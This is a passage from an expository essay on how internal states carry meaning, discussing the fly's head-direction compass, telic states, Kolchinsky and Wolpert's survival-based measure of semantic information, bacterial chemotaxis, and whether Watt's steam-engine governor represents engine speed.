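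Flies also use this system to follow odors. In *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila* (Siliciano, Minni and colleagues, 2026), flies followed the edge of a virtual corridor of vinegar odor, repeatedly walking out into clean air and coming back. The compass bump was about as large and wide inside the odor as outside. In six flies, the researchers recorded the compass and FC2 together, and sometimes moved the corridor's edge 3 mm farther away while a fly was on its way back. Once a fly was outside, its FC2 bump began to point back to the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. The goal changed repeatedly because of what the fly had just experienced, while the compass kept tracking the fly's heading.

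The comparison is one of several influences on a turn. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025) traces the inputs to a neuron that carries steering commands out of the brain. These inputs include signals about smell and temperature as well as the output of PFL3. A strong smell could presumably override a fly's chosen direction without changing either the compass or the goal signal.

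### Changed correlation and changed effect

We can tell the two kinds of change apart by keeping the animal's situation the same, changing its goal, and looking at the internal state. If the state is unchanged but the animal does something different, the goal has changed only the state's effect. This is true of the fly's compass, as far as these recordings show. The bump for east helps cause a left turn when the goal is northeast and a right turn when the goal is south.

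The bump's content can therefore stay the same when the goal changes. On Millikan's theory, that content is whatever the bump had to match on past occasions when the steering cells got a fly to its goal. It had to match the fly's heading, wherever the goal was. Each new goal does change the bump's significance to the fly, which MacKay describes in terms of states of readiness.

The compass also helps to answer Ludwig's complaint that training connects a state to one particular movement, whereas a belief can lead to many. The bump for east can lead to different movements on different occasions, and this needs only a second signal and a way of comparing the two. The flexibility Ludwig asked for therefore doesn't require anything very sophisticated, though this is still a long way from a human belief.

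An individual steering cell's firing, unlike the compass signal, relates to heading differently when the goal changes. So whether a goal changes a correlation or an effect depends on which internal state we consider. A change in the compass's effect is a change in what the steering cells' firing correlates with.

The same is true of the mice. Activity in the olfactory regions distinguished the odors whether or not the mouse was thirsty, so thirst mainly changed what that activity caused. In many other regions, thirst changed whether activity correlated with the odor. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that some of that later activity may have had more to do with preparing to lick than with the smell. If a mouse prepares to lick after only one of two odors, its motor cells will carry information about the odor, even if their function has nothing to do with smell.

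Mutual information can be a misleading test of whether a goal has changed what a state correlates with. If a perfect compass distinguishes eight directions and a wandering fly faces each of them equally often, the compass carries 3 bits about heading. If the fly then chooses a goal and faces that way 93% of the time, with 1% for each of the other directions, the figure falls to about 0.56 bits. The compass works as before, but there is less uncertainty about heading for it to remove. Comparing the state's activity at each heading is a better test.

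### Telic states

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) propose that an animal's goal determines together the description of the situations it can be in and the value of each one. Most models of learning start with the description and then assign the values. Amir and colleagues take their idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the 7th century, who argued that we class different objects as cups because they all serve our purpose when we want to drink.

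In their theory, an experience is a sequence of actions and observations, such as a rat's turns in a maze and what it finds after each one. A policy is a way of choosing actions. In a given environment, each policy produces a probability distribution over experiences, making some more likely than others. A goal ranks these distributions, so that for any two, either one is better or they are equally good. A *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose, is a class of distributions that the goal ranks as equal.

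Suppose that a rat has three policies for exploring a maze:

| Policy | Chance of finding food | Chance of finding water |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% |
| B | 80% | 60% |
| C | 30% | 60% |

If the rat is hungry and cares only about food, A and B belong to one telic state and C to another. If it is thirsty and cares only about water, B and C belong together and A is on its own. The maze is the same, but the difference between A and B matters only to the thirsty rat. Learning then means changing the policy so that the experiences it produces become statistically closer to those in a preferred telic state.

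On this theory, an internal state's correlations change with the rat's needs. A state that marked the better class would correlate with the chance of food when the rat was hungry and with the chance of water when it was thirsty.

Much of the mouse data fits this. A sated mouse has little use for the difference between the two odors, and in many regions of its brain the decoder could no longer tell them apart. Amir and colleagues also expect experiences that serve a goal equally well to differ at the sensory level and become more alike at higher levels of processing. The mouse data does not test this directly, but the odors remained distinguishable in the olfactory regions, which is at least consistent with it.

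The fly's compass fits the theory less well, because it keeps every heading distinct, even headings that call for much the same turn. The steering cells come closer, since a fly facing east with a goal to the northeast gets the same total steering signal as a fly facing south with a goal to the southeast. So the fly seems to describe its situation independently of its current goal, and to sort situations by what the goal requires only at a later stage.

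This arrangement is useful because a hungry rat that kept no record of how A and B differ would have to explore the maze again as soon as it became thirsty. A fly with a separate compass can take up a new goal immediately. The theory seems to require something similar, because the rat can't sort its policies into classes without some estimate of where each one leads.

Telic states also don't solve the problem of error. Suppose someone removes the food that B used to lead to, and the hungry rat goes on treating A and B as equally good. The rat is mistaken about what the maze contains, but its goal hasn't changed, and it still ranks policies by the chance of food.

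## Measuring which distinctions matter to a system's survival

A telic state depends on a goal that somebody has already specified, such as finding food. Kolchinsky and Wolpert start from a goal that nearly every living thing has, survival, and try to measure how much of a system's information serves it. They destroy a correlation between a system and its surroundings and see whether the system then survives less well.

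They illustrate this with rocks, hurricanes and birds. All three correlate with their surroundings, but only the birds depend on that correlation to survive. If we swapped rocks between fields, the rocks would be no more likely to crumble within a year. If we moved hurricanes to other patches of warm ocean, they would be about as strong an hour later. But if we moved birds that had hidden food for the winter to other forests, they couldn't find their stores, and more of them would die.

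### Scrambling a correlation

The researcher starts by dividing the world into a system X and an environment Y. They also choose a period of time, written τ, and specify how likely each combination of system and environment is at the start. A viability function V then measures how well the system exists at the end of the period. V could be the probability that an animal is alive, or its expected lifetime, but Kolchinsky and Wolpert use negative entropy:

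V = Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

The sum runs over every state x the system might be in at time τ. V is zero if the system is certain to be in one state, and it falls as the system's state becomes less predictable. Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose this measure because very few arrangements of matter are alive. They cite an estimate that the atoms of an E. coli bacterium have about 2^46,000,000 possible arrangements for every one that makes a living cell. So if the atoms could be in almost any arrangement, the bacterium is almost certainly dead.

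Next, the researcher merges some of the environment's states, so that the system no longer distinguishes them. If φ(y) is the group that contains the environmental state y, the scrambled relation between system and environment is

q(x | y) = p(x | φ(y))

For example, suppose some birds have hidden food under an oak and others under a pine, and each bird remembers which. To merge oak and pine, the researcher gives each bird a memory drawn at random from the whole group, so its memory no longer depends on where its own food is. The researcher then lets events run as before and measures viability again.

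Merging all the environment's states destroys the whole correlation. The resulting loss of viability is the *value of information*:

value of information = V(actual) − V(fully scrambled)

This shows whether the information matters, but not which part of it does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system whose food is equally likely to be in either of two places. The system has one bit of information that specifies where the food is, and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits would halve its chance of finding the food, but so would scrambling only the bit about the food's location.

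To find that bit, the researcher compares every possible way of merging the environment's states. Among those that leave viability exactly as it was, the *optimal intervention* is the one that preserves the least mutual information. Any further scrambling would change how well the system survives, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert count everything that remains as semantic information:

φ_opt = the φ with the smallest I_φ(X; Y), given that V(φ) = V(actual)

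amount of semantic information = I_opt(X; Y)

semantic content of state x = q_opt(y | x), for every y

In the example, the optimal intervention preserves 1 bit and scrambles the other 1,000. The semantic content of a system's state is a list of probabilities, one for each state of the environment, calculated after the researcher has removed every distinction that doesn't affect survival.

### Food in one of five places

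Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a simulated agent that lives on a line of five places. It starts at place 3, and food is equally likely to be at any of the five. The agent has an internal target that matches the food's location perfectly, and at each step it moves toward the target. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food, and it dies if it goes five steps without eating.

The target carries log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about the food. But the agent can already reach food at places 2, 3 and 4 from where it starts, so it doesn't need to distinguish them. The optimal intervention merges those three places and keeps 1 and 5 separate. The groups have probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, which gives

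−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 1.37 bits

So 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are semantic. When the target is 2, the state's content is that the food is at place 2, 3 or 4, each with probability one third.

The value of the information is 22.1 bits. It can be this high because value measures a difference in the agent's final entropy, and in the model, a dead agent has 100 bits of entropy. With a random target, the agent would miss food at either end three times in five and so die 24% of the time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also compare this benefit with the minimum energy physically required to acquire the information, and find that the benefit is about 9.5 times as large.

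The same method gives a clear answer for the hunting animal with one light-sensitive cell, if its net food stands in for viability. The cell carries 0.53 bits about the animal's surroundings, all of it through shadows. Suppose we merge all situations with prey into one, whether or not there is a shadow, and all situations without prey into another. The cell is still active 82% of the time when there is prey and 18% when there is not, so in 200 occasions the animal still makes 100 lunges and 82 catches, and gains 310 units of food. The merging leaves 0.32 bits, and every other merging that keeps the food at 310 units leaves more.

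So 0.32 of the cell's 0.53 bits are semantic, and the distinction that matters is between prey and no prey. Like Shea's test, the method therefore selects *prey* over both the nearer shadow and the disjunction *prey or leaf*. Shea asks which correlation would help most if it were stronger, whereas Kolchinsky and Wolpert ask which correlations the animal could lose without harm.

### Stored and observed information

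A bird's memory of where it hid food is already there when the period begins, so Kolchinsky and Wolpert call it *stored* semantic information. A bacterium swimming toward food has to keep measuring its surroundings, and what it learns this way is *observed* semantic information.

To measure this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert use *transfer entropy*, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000. The transfer entropy from the environment to the system at time t is

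T = I(Y_t ; X_t+1 | X_t)

Transfer entropy is the number of bits that the environment's present state adds to a prediction of the system's next state, for someone who already knows the system's present state. Suppose that food is equally likely to be at A or B, and that an animal starts with no stored information about the food's location but finds out in the first step. The transfer entropy in that step is 1 bit. The researcher scrambles the transfer entropy by leaving the starting conditions alone and changing how the animal's next state depends on where the food is.

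Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy has a direction. Information that flows from a system to its environment can also keep the system going. For example, an artificial pancreas measures a patient's blood sugar and delivers insulin. If the patient is the system, the device observing it is part of the environment.

### How accurately a forager has to aim

Listing every way of merging the environment's states is easy in the five-place model but impractical for an animal moving through a large space. Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) therefore used a simpler method in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. They simulated a forager that burns fuel as it crosses a flat square at constant speed. It senses food within a distance R and collects any food within a smaller distance r. When it senses food, it turns toward the food and travels straight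 ahead until it collects something.

To scramble the information, Sowinski and colleagues made the forager's aim less accurate. At noise level η, its heading was wrong by a random angle of up to 180° × η in either direction, so each time it detected food, it received log₂(1/η) bits about the food's direction. If η is 1/8, for example, the error is at most 22.5° and the forager gets 3 bits. They tried 200 noise levels, with 10,000 runs at each, and measured the forager's viability by its average lifetime.

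As they increased the noise from zero, the average lifetime at first hardly changed. It then began to fall steeply. The reason is geometric. If food is at distance R and the forager's heading is wrong by an angle θ, its path passes the food at a distance of R sin θ. The forager still collects the food if this is no more than r, so it never misses as long as its largest error is no more than arcsin(r/R). The information it needs is therefore

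T_c = log₂(π / arcsin(r/R))

If r is half of R, the largest safe error is 30°, or π/6, and the forager needs log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits. The main simulations used a sensing distance four times the collecting distance.

| Sensing distance R | Largest safe error | Information needed per detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2r | 30° | 2.58 bits |
| 4r | 14.5° | 3.64 bits |
| 10r | 5.7° | 4.97 bits |

An animal that senses food from farther away therefore needs to aim more accurately. The threshold doesn't depend on how fast the forager moves or uses energy. In the simulations, it stayed the same at six different speeds and with three other ways of searching.

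Sowinski and colleagues also measured how much each extra bit adds to the forager's lifetime. This "viability per bit" was low for a forager with very poor aim, highest near the threshold, and low again beyond it, because one more bit does little for a forager that will usually miss anyway or for one that never misses.

The plateau isn't perfectly flat. A forager with a small error still reaches the food but travels slightly farther, so better aim always adds a little to its lifetime. Perfect aim would take infinitely many bits, and if we followed the 2018 definition strictly and allowed no loss of viability, all of them would be semantic. The threshold is a sensible cutoff only if we are willing to ignore small losses.

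The value of the information also depends on how plentiful food is, because even a forager that sets off in random directions will sometimes run into food. Each forager began with half a tank of fuel. At the main settings, one that chose its directions at random would survive, on average, for the time it takes to burn 0.83 of a full tank. If it moved two and a half times as fast without burning fuel any faster, it would replace fuel as quickly as it burned it and could survive indefinitely without knowing where anything was.

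### How little a bacterium needs to know

Researchers have also measured how much information real cells acquire and how well they use it. E. coli swims straight for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It is too small to reliably compare a chemical's concentrations at its two ends, so it compares the present concentration with the recent one. If the concentration of an attractant is rising, the cell tends to swim longer before it tumbles, so it gradually drifts toward higher concentrations.

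Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, worked out how fast a cell can drift with a given amount of information. They couldn't use the mutual information between the chemical signal and the cell's behavior, because the cell's own swimming changes the concentration around it. The two would correlate even in a cell that ignored the attractant. They therefore used the transfer entropy from signal to behavior, I, in bits per second, and showed that

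v / v₀ ≤ F √(I ln 2 / 12D)

Here v is the cell's drift speed up the gradient, v₀ is its swimming speed, and D measures how quickly random jostling turns it off course. F, a number between 0 and 1, depends on how the cell swims and tumbles and was about 0.53 for a typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times as much information to double its maximum drift speed.

A cell would need about 1 bit of information per second to know before each tumble whether the concentration was rising or falling. But under the bound, a hundredth of a bit per second is enough to climb at about 6% of its swimming speed.

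To find out how much information the cells actually acquire, Mattingly and colleagues fixed cells to glass and exposed them to small changes in an attractant. They used fluorescence to track the activity of kinases, enzymes near the start of the pathway from receptors to motors. They measured the response in 442 cells and the random variation in 262, and combined these figures with recordings of freely swimming cells. They found that cells acquired information at a rate of 0.22 × g² bits per second, where g is the steepness of the gradient per millimeter. If the concentration rises by about 20% per millimeter, this comes to 0.009 bits per second, or one bit about every two minutes.

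In gradients like these, the cells drifted at about 66% of the maximum speed this much information allows. So most of the information that reaches the kinases must also reach the motors and affect where the cell goes. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) supports this with a different method, finding that in weak gradients the motors are not the main limit on information flow.

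The cells could in principle acquire much more information. In 1977 the physicists Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria come close to the limit set by the random arrival of molecules at the cell's surface. In *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024) measured the kinases again and found that they carry about a hundredth of the information those arrivals make available. In very shallow gradients the proportion reached at most about 1.4%. Most of the loss comes from random variation inside the cell, not from the scarcity of molecules.

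*Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) suggests that the cells may not need more information, citing earlier work in which drift speed varied by only a few percent across a wide range of noise levels. But in the simulations by Mattingly and colleagues, an ideal cell that used all the information in the arriving molecules climbed a few times faster. In their model, then, more information would help a cell climb. None of these measurements shows whether it would help the cell survive.

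Sending more information can make navigation worse. *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation* (Das and ten Wolde, 2026) analyzes a model cell that tries to stay near a peak of attractant. Information flows from the surroundings into the cell and then back to its future surroundings, because the cell's movements determine what it will sense next. In shallow gradients, these two flows are enough to determine how well the cell does. Performance rises in proportion to the inward flow, but for a given inward flow it is best when the outward flow is about 0.21 in the model's units. If the outward flow rises to 1, performance falls by 37%. A cell that reacts too strongly to a noisy signal passes on noise along with a lot of information.

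### Who chooses what counts as viability?

Economists and engineers have long measured useful information by assuming a goal and asking how much the information helps achieve it. Information about tomorrow's share prices, for example, is worth whatever extra profit a trader could make by knowing it. In *rate-distortion theory*, which Mattingly and colleagues used to derive their bound, the researcher assigns a penalty to each kind of error and then calculates the least information needed to keep the penalty below a given level.

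Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that such measures show what matters to the person who chose the goal, not to the system. Yet they admit that in their own theory the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist analyzing the system". Sowinski and colleagues describe viability as endogenous, meaning that it comes from the system itself. In a review of the field in *Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) take a position in between, writing that viability is "usually not" an externally imposed utility function. In their January preprint, *The Physics of Life*, they had written simply "not".

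Both descriptions are partly right. Once we decide to measure the forager's lifetime, how long it lives depends on how it interacts with its food, not on what we think. But nothing about the forager requires us to measure lifetime instead of entropy, and the choice can matter. An animal that freezes solid may be in a more predictable state than a live one, so it could count as more viable if we measured viability by negative entropy. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that a system can have low entropy without being able to maintain itself. Sowinski and colleagues found the same threshold when they replaced the average lifetime with the median and other percentiles, but these are all measures of lifetime.

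Kolchinsky and Wolpert give some reasons to prefer viability to an ordinary utility function. They require a viability function to apply to any physical system, whether a rock, a person or a galaxy, whereas a trader's profit applies only to traders. A system also has to exist to achieve almost anything else. These are good reasons to study survival, but they don't show that survival is the system's own goal. That claim depends on an idea from outside the theory, that organisms work to maintain themselves.

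The researcher also chooses the period, the starting conditions and the boundary of the system. The period matters because a bird's memory of its winter food has almost no value over an hour but may have a great deal over a year. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest making all three choices to maximize the measured semantic information, which might even reveal which parts of the world are agents. This approach would give a single answer more often, but the researcher would still be the one who decided to maximize.

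The amount also depends on how we scramble the information. For a forager whose sensing distance is 2r, adding noise to its aim gave a threshold of 2.58 bits. If we instead divide the directions around it into equal sectors and merge all the directions within each, as the 2018 procedure requires, the forager may head for one edge of a sector when the food is at the other. Each sector can therefore be no wider than 30°. That makes 12 sectors, so the threshold is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits, exactly one bit more than with noise.

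Sometimes we can measure how much information a system needs without being able to say what that information is about. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a system that has information about several equally good sources of food but has time to reach only one. There may then be more than one optimal intervention, each preserving information about a different source. They interpret this as redundancy, which seems right for measuring the amount. It is less satisfactory as an account of what the system's states are about, since an animal that remembers two stores of food presumably remembers both.

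### Harmful information and false information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert want to allow for mistaken semantic information, and say that semantic information is mistaken when its value is negative. Their example is a version of the five-place agent that moves away from its target. If the food is at either end, the agent moves to the opposite end and starves. With a random target, it would sometimes move toward the food by accident. This agent has the same 2.32 bits of information as the first, and the same 1.37 of them are semantic, but their value is −13.7 bits.

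This agent's information is harmful, but it isn't false. Its target is always exactly where the food is, and the harm comes from what the agent does about it. If the original agent's target were wrong on one run in a hundred, the information would still have a large positive value, because value belongs to the correlation over many runs. But on that one run, the agent would be mistaken about where the food is.

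The theory does contain something closer to an account of error. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also define the semantic information in a single combination of system state x and environmental state y:

s(x; y) = log₂ [q_opt(x, y) / (q_opt(x) q_opt(y))]

This is positive if x makes y more likely and negative if it makes y less likely. When the hunting animal's cell is active, the value is log₂(0.82/0.5), or 0.71 bits, if there is prey and log₂(0.18/0.5), or −1.47 bits, if there is none. A negative value therefore identifies the occasions when the cell misleads the animal. The measure also gives the right result for the agent that flees from food, whose target never misleads it.

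Even so, a state can be misleading without being false. The semantic content of the active cell is an 82% probability of prey. A leaf doesn't make that content false, any more than one dry day refutes a forecast of an 82% chance of rain. To say that the cell is wrong about the leaf, we have to replace the probability with the claim that there is prey. Millikan's theory gives a reason to do so, because the presence of prey explained the past successes. Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately leave history out, so they would need another reason.

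Leaving out history has the advantage that the theory applies to Swampman and newly built machines as readily as to frogs. But it also means that a change in the surroundings can remove a state's semantic information without any change inside the animal. If food became so plentiful that a forager could live on whatever it bumped into, its sense of direction would no longer affect its survival, but it would be odd to conclude that its internal states had stopped being about where the food was. Artiga and Sebastián raised a similar objection to Usher's statistical theory, under which killing enough bees could change what a predator's state represents.

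### Is survival too coarse a goal?

Much of what animals keep track of makes little difference to whether they survive. The monkeys in Mante's experiment reported the color or direction of moving dots in return for juice. Scrambling what their brains registered about the dots would have earned them less juice but hardly shortened their lives. On a strict reading of the theory, very little of that information was semantic, even though it explains where the monkeys moved their eyes. A rat that presses a lever to stimulate its own brain has information about where the lever is, but that information may have no survival value.

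Reproduction is a problem too. Some male marsupials risk death to mate, so if viability means how long a male lives, his information about where to find females would have negative value. One reply is to treat the whole population as the system. Bartlett and colleagues discuss a measure of this kind, the *fitness value of information*, which they regard as a special case of semantic information.

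Suppose that each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and that a plant can produce seeds suited to one or the other. Only seeds that suit the year survive. Without any information about the coming year, the plants do best in the long run by producing half of each kind, and half the seeds die every year. If the plants had a cue that was always right, all the seeds would survive and the population's yearly growth factor would double. If the cue is right 90% of the time, they do best by making 90% of their seeds the kind it favors. In this simple case, each bit of information the cue carries doubles the growth factor, so the 90% cue, which carries 0.53 bits, multiplies it by 2^0.53, or about 1.44.

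This gives information about mates or offspring a positive value, but it doesn't help with the monkeys and their dots. For them, it would be better to replace survival with the outcome the monkey has learned to achieve. The mathematics allows this. In their work on E. coli, Mattingly and colleagues assumed that the cell's goal is to climb a chemical gradient, and could then show that the information that matters for climbing is how fast the concentration is changing at that moment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method of scrambling would work just as well with one of Shea's task functions in place of viability. It would no longer be a theory of where goals come from, but it would still be a good way to measure which distinctions matter for a goal.

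### What remains to be done

Bartlett and colleagues compare the method to gene knockout experiments, in which geneticists disable a gene to see what an organism can't do without it. An "information knockout" could show that a correlation matters before anyone knows the mechanism behind it. They suggest using it on mixtures of RNA and short proteins in research on the origin of life. Researchers would randomize parts of the molecules' sequences and see whether the mixture could still copy itself.

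Most of the work so far has used computer models, and Bartlett and colleagues describe several obstacles to going further. The results can change substantially depending on how researchers describe the system's states and label their data. Viability may depend on events over a long time, during which the system itself changes, so information that matters now may not matter later. New kinds of organism or habitat may also appear, making the researcher's original list of possible states out of date.

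The calculations can also take a lot of computing time. Sowinski and colleagues needed about 8,000 hours of processor time to simulate the simple forager for a single choice of settings. To measure its information about the environment, they had to simplify and consider only its heading, whether it had a target and where the nearest food was. Bartlett and colleagues expect that more complicated systems will require approximations. They also propose experiments on simple molecules that copy themselves in a flow reactor, a vessel with a constant supply of fresh material. Weak and strong light would favor different molecules, so researchers could alternate the two and measure whether the mixture grows faster when its current composition carries information about the upcoming light.

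## The steam-engine governor: whether part of a working controller represents

James Watt's steam-engine governor is an eighteenth-century device that keeps an engine running at a fairly steady speed. Its arms rise as the engine speeds up, and if someone scrambled the relation between the arms' angle and the engine's speed, the engine would race or stall. The governor would therefore pass any test that works by scrambling a correlation, but philosophers still disagree about whether the angle *represents* the speed or is just one part of a working machine. The governor makes a good test case because nobody is tempted to say it thinks, and because two short equations describe nearly everything it does.

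### How the governor works

Mill owners needed their engines to turn steadily, but an engine's speed depends on how much steam it gets and how much work it is doing. Connecting one more loom would slow the engine and disturb the looms already running. A worker could adjust the steam valve by hand, but might not react fast enough.

Watt's solution came from windmills. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each ending in a metal ball. When the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outward and the arms rise. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve, so the valve partly closes as the arms rise and opens as they fall.

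Weinberger (2025), in *Homeostasis and Causal Control*, gives the standard equation for the arms:

θ″ = (nω)² cos θ sin θ − (g/l) sin θ − rθ′

Here θ is the angle between the arms and the vertical, θ′ is how fast the angle is changing, and θ″ is its acceleration. The engine's speed is ω, and the spindle turns n times for each turn of the engine. The first term is the outward push from the spinning. The second is the pull of gravity, which depends on its strength g and the arms' length l. The third is friction, which stops the arms from swinging forever.

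At constant speed, the arms settle at the angle where the first two terms cancel, so cos θ = g/(l(nω)²). For arms 30 cm long, this gives the following angles.

| Spindle speed (turns per minute) | Angle of the arms |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0° |
| 55 | 10° |
| 60 | 34° |
| 65 | 45° |
| 70 | 53° |

Below about 54.6 turns per minute the arms hang straight down, so their angle carries no information about how far below that speed the engine is running. Above that, each speed has its own angle.

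The second equation describes the engine:

Iω′ = P₁ − P

P₁ is the turning force from the steam, P is the opposing force from the work the engine is doing, and I measures how hard it is to change the engine's speed. The speed is steady only when the two forces are equal. P₁ depends on the valve, which in turn depends on the angle, and this closes the loop.

Weinberger points out that the governor can't keep the speed constant, although most descriptions say it does. Suppose the spindle is making 60 turns per minute and the arms are at 34° when someone connects more looms. The engine now needs more steam, so the valve has to stay further open and the arms have to stay lower. If the new load needs an arm angle of 30°, the spindle will settle at about 58.6 turns per minute. If the speed returned to exactly 60, the arms would return to 34° and the engine wouldn't get enough steam. Engineers didn't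 build controllers that could hold a quantity constant until the 1920s.

### Van Gelder's arguments and Bechtel's reply

In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder offered the governor as a model of how minds might work without representations. He contrasted it with an imaginary computer doing the same job. The computer would measure the speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate how much to adjust the valve, make the adjustment and start again. To do its calculations, it would need an internal symbol for the speed. Watt's governor has no such steps, because the arms and the engine are moving all the time, each affecting the other.

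Van Gelder accepted that a representation is, at its core, a state that stands in for something else and so lets a system behave appropriately towards it, but he denied that the governor's arm angle is such a state. In *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, Bechtel identifies four arguments for this denial and answers each.

Van Gelder's first argument was that calling the angle of the arms a representation explains nothing further, since engineers explain how the governor works without using the word. Bechtel replies that an explanation can rely on the idea without using the word, and that van Gelder's own explanation does. The governor has three parts that work on different principles. Steam pressure and the resistance of the load determine the speed of the flywheel, centrifugal force determines the angle of the arms, and a mechanical linkage sets the valve. The flywheel's speed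 can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn the speed into an angle that the linkage can use. Most people see at once that the angle stands in for the speed, so nobody bothers to say it, but one would point it out first to someone who didn't understand the machine.

The second argument was that a correlation between the arms' angle and the speed would not be enough for representation. Bechtel agrees. He holds that a representation needs a user as well as something to represent, and that the valve is the user here, because the arms are there so that the valve can respond to the speed.

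Van Gelder then argued that the angle and the speed do not even correlate properly, because the arms lag the speed except when the engine is running steadily. If the spindle suddenly went from 60 to 65 turns per minute, the arms would pass through all the angles between 34° and 45°, and would probably overshoot. As the arms rose, their angle would match a speed below the actual speed, but it would already be moving the valve.

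This argument is weak because a correlation can be imperfect, and on Shea's definition it only has to change a probability. Bechtel adds that anyone who thinks an effect can represent its cause should expect some delay, and that a lagging state can be a slightly inaccurate representation.

Van Gelder thought his fourth argument was the deepest. The angle and the speed continuously determine each other, and he thought this relationship was too subtle and complex for the concept of representation to describe. Bechtel answers that a state can stand in for something it also helps change.

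Bechtel seems right, because the same mutual influence occurs in cases that are hard to explain without representation. A fly's compass signal affects which way the fly turns, and turning changes the heading that the signal tracks. If influence in both directions ruled out representation, almost nothing that guides an animal's movements could represent anything about those movements. The two directions can also be separated, since the first equation describes what the arms do at a given engine speed and the second describes what the speed does at a given valve opening.

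The reply to the first argument is less secure. We can describe everything Bechtel mentions as a chain of causes in which speed raises the arms and the arms close the valve. The chain works the same way whether or not we add that the arms' angle stands in for the speed. Bechtel mainly adds the reason the arms are there, and it isn't obvious that being there for this reason is enough to make something a representation.

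Bechtel calls the angle only a very low-level representation, though, far from the concepts and diagrams that people reason with. He also suggests that van Gelder and his allies mostly object to representations in the format of sentences. A continuously changing angle doesn't have that format, but it may still stand in for something.

### Chemero's test

In *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, Chemero (2000) thought that arguments against representation in cognitive science often lacked detail, and set out to supply it. He proposed a definition based on function, much like Millikan's, in which a state of a system is a representation if it meets three conditions.

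1. It stands between a producer and a consumer that selection, learning or design has fitted to each other.
2. Its function is to adapt the consumer to some condition, so that the system behaves in a way that suits that condition, even on occasions when the condition is absent.
3. It belongs to a system of states, in which other states adapt the consumer to other conditions in a corresponding way.

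The governor meets all three conditions. The spindle and arms are the producer, the linkage and valve are the consumer, and Watt designed them to work together. An arm angle of 45° adapts the valve to a spindle speed of 65, and other angles adapt it to other speeds.

The governor meets the second condition. If someone props up its arms, the valve stays nearly closed and the engine slows to a halt. The valve and linkage still work properly. Their response would be right at high speed, but the speed is low. This looks like misrepresentation, and it has the same form as the frog's snap at a pellet.

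The test alone doesn't establish why the angle should represent speed in particular. When the engine runs steadily at a given boiler pressure, each workload also has its own angle. Weinberger argues that the governor's more important job is to match the supply of steam to demand, and that it does this by letting the workload control the steam. If this is what the governor is for, perhaps the angle represents the workload.

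In the governor Watt built, the angle of the arms is better understood as representing speed than workload. If the boiler pressure drops while the workload stays the same, the engine slows and the arms fall, so the angle still matches the speed but no longer matches the workload. Watt also wanted a steady speed. But if someone built an identical device into a larger machine to keep supply equal to demand, there would be a fair case for saying that its angle represented demand. As with the two animals that had identical light-sensitive cells, what the state represents depends partly on the goal it serves.

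Weinberger also notes that the angle both measures the speed and sets the valve. There is no separate command to the valve, so the angle is at best one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which describe and direct at once.

### Does it help to call the angle a representation?

Chemero separates two claims that opponents of representation might be making. The first is that systems such as the governor don't contain representations. He thinks this is probably false, since the governor passes the test. The second is that our best explanations of these systems don't need to mention representations, which he thinks might turn out to be true. Once we have the equations, we can predict the arm angle and the engine speed at every moment, and saying that the angle represents the speed doesn't improve the predictions.

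Chemero compares this to a dispute in physics from around 1900. Ernst Mach held that physicists could manage with equations relating the quantities they measured, while Ludwig Boltzmann argued that they also needed atoms. Boltzmann's side won, partly because atoms explained things that the heat equations did not, such as the jittering of tiny grains in water. So an extra idea that leads to something new can be worth having even when the equations already fit the known facts.

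Thinking of the angle as representing speed might help an engineer a little. Suppose a mill needs a governor for a spindle that turns 40 times a minute. An engineer who thinks of the arms as a speed gauge will naturally ask what range of speeds the gauge covers. Arms 30 cm long would be useless, because they would hang straight down at that speed. They would have to be longer than about 56 cm, or the spindle would have to turn faster. But these figures come from the equation, and an engineer could use it to find the problem without thinking about gauges.

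The philosopher Nielsen replied to Chemero in 2010 that a representational account of the governor doesn't really compete with the equations. In Nielsen's view, such an account could add something to the equations only if it were as detailed as they are, and it would then be hard to see as their rival. Nielsen suggests calling the result a dynamical account of the governor's representational structure. The equation for the arms fits this description well, because it gives the arm angle for each speed, how quickly the angle catches up when the speed changes, and the speed below which the arms stop responding.

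Nielsen's answer shows that the two descriptions are compatible, but not that we need both. William Ramsey, another philosopher, sets a stricter standard. In 1997 he asked whether the supposed representations in artificial neural networks "earn their explanatory keep", and he later applied the same standard much more widely. He argues that if a state only reacts to one thing and causes another, we should call it a relay rather than a representation.

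It is hard to show that the governor meets this demand. In an old car, for example, a cable runs from the accelerator pedal to the throttle. The cable's position corresponds to the pedal's, designers put it there so that the throttle could respond to the pedal, and if it sticks, the engine races with nobody pressing the pedal. The cable therefore seems to pass Chemero's test, including the requirement about misrepresentation. Yet most people would say that it just connects the pedal to the throttle. One could accept that the cable represents the driver's pressing, but then "representation" would cover almost every adjustable link in a well-designed machine.

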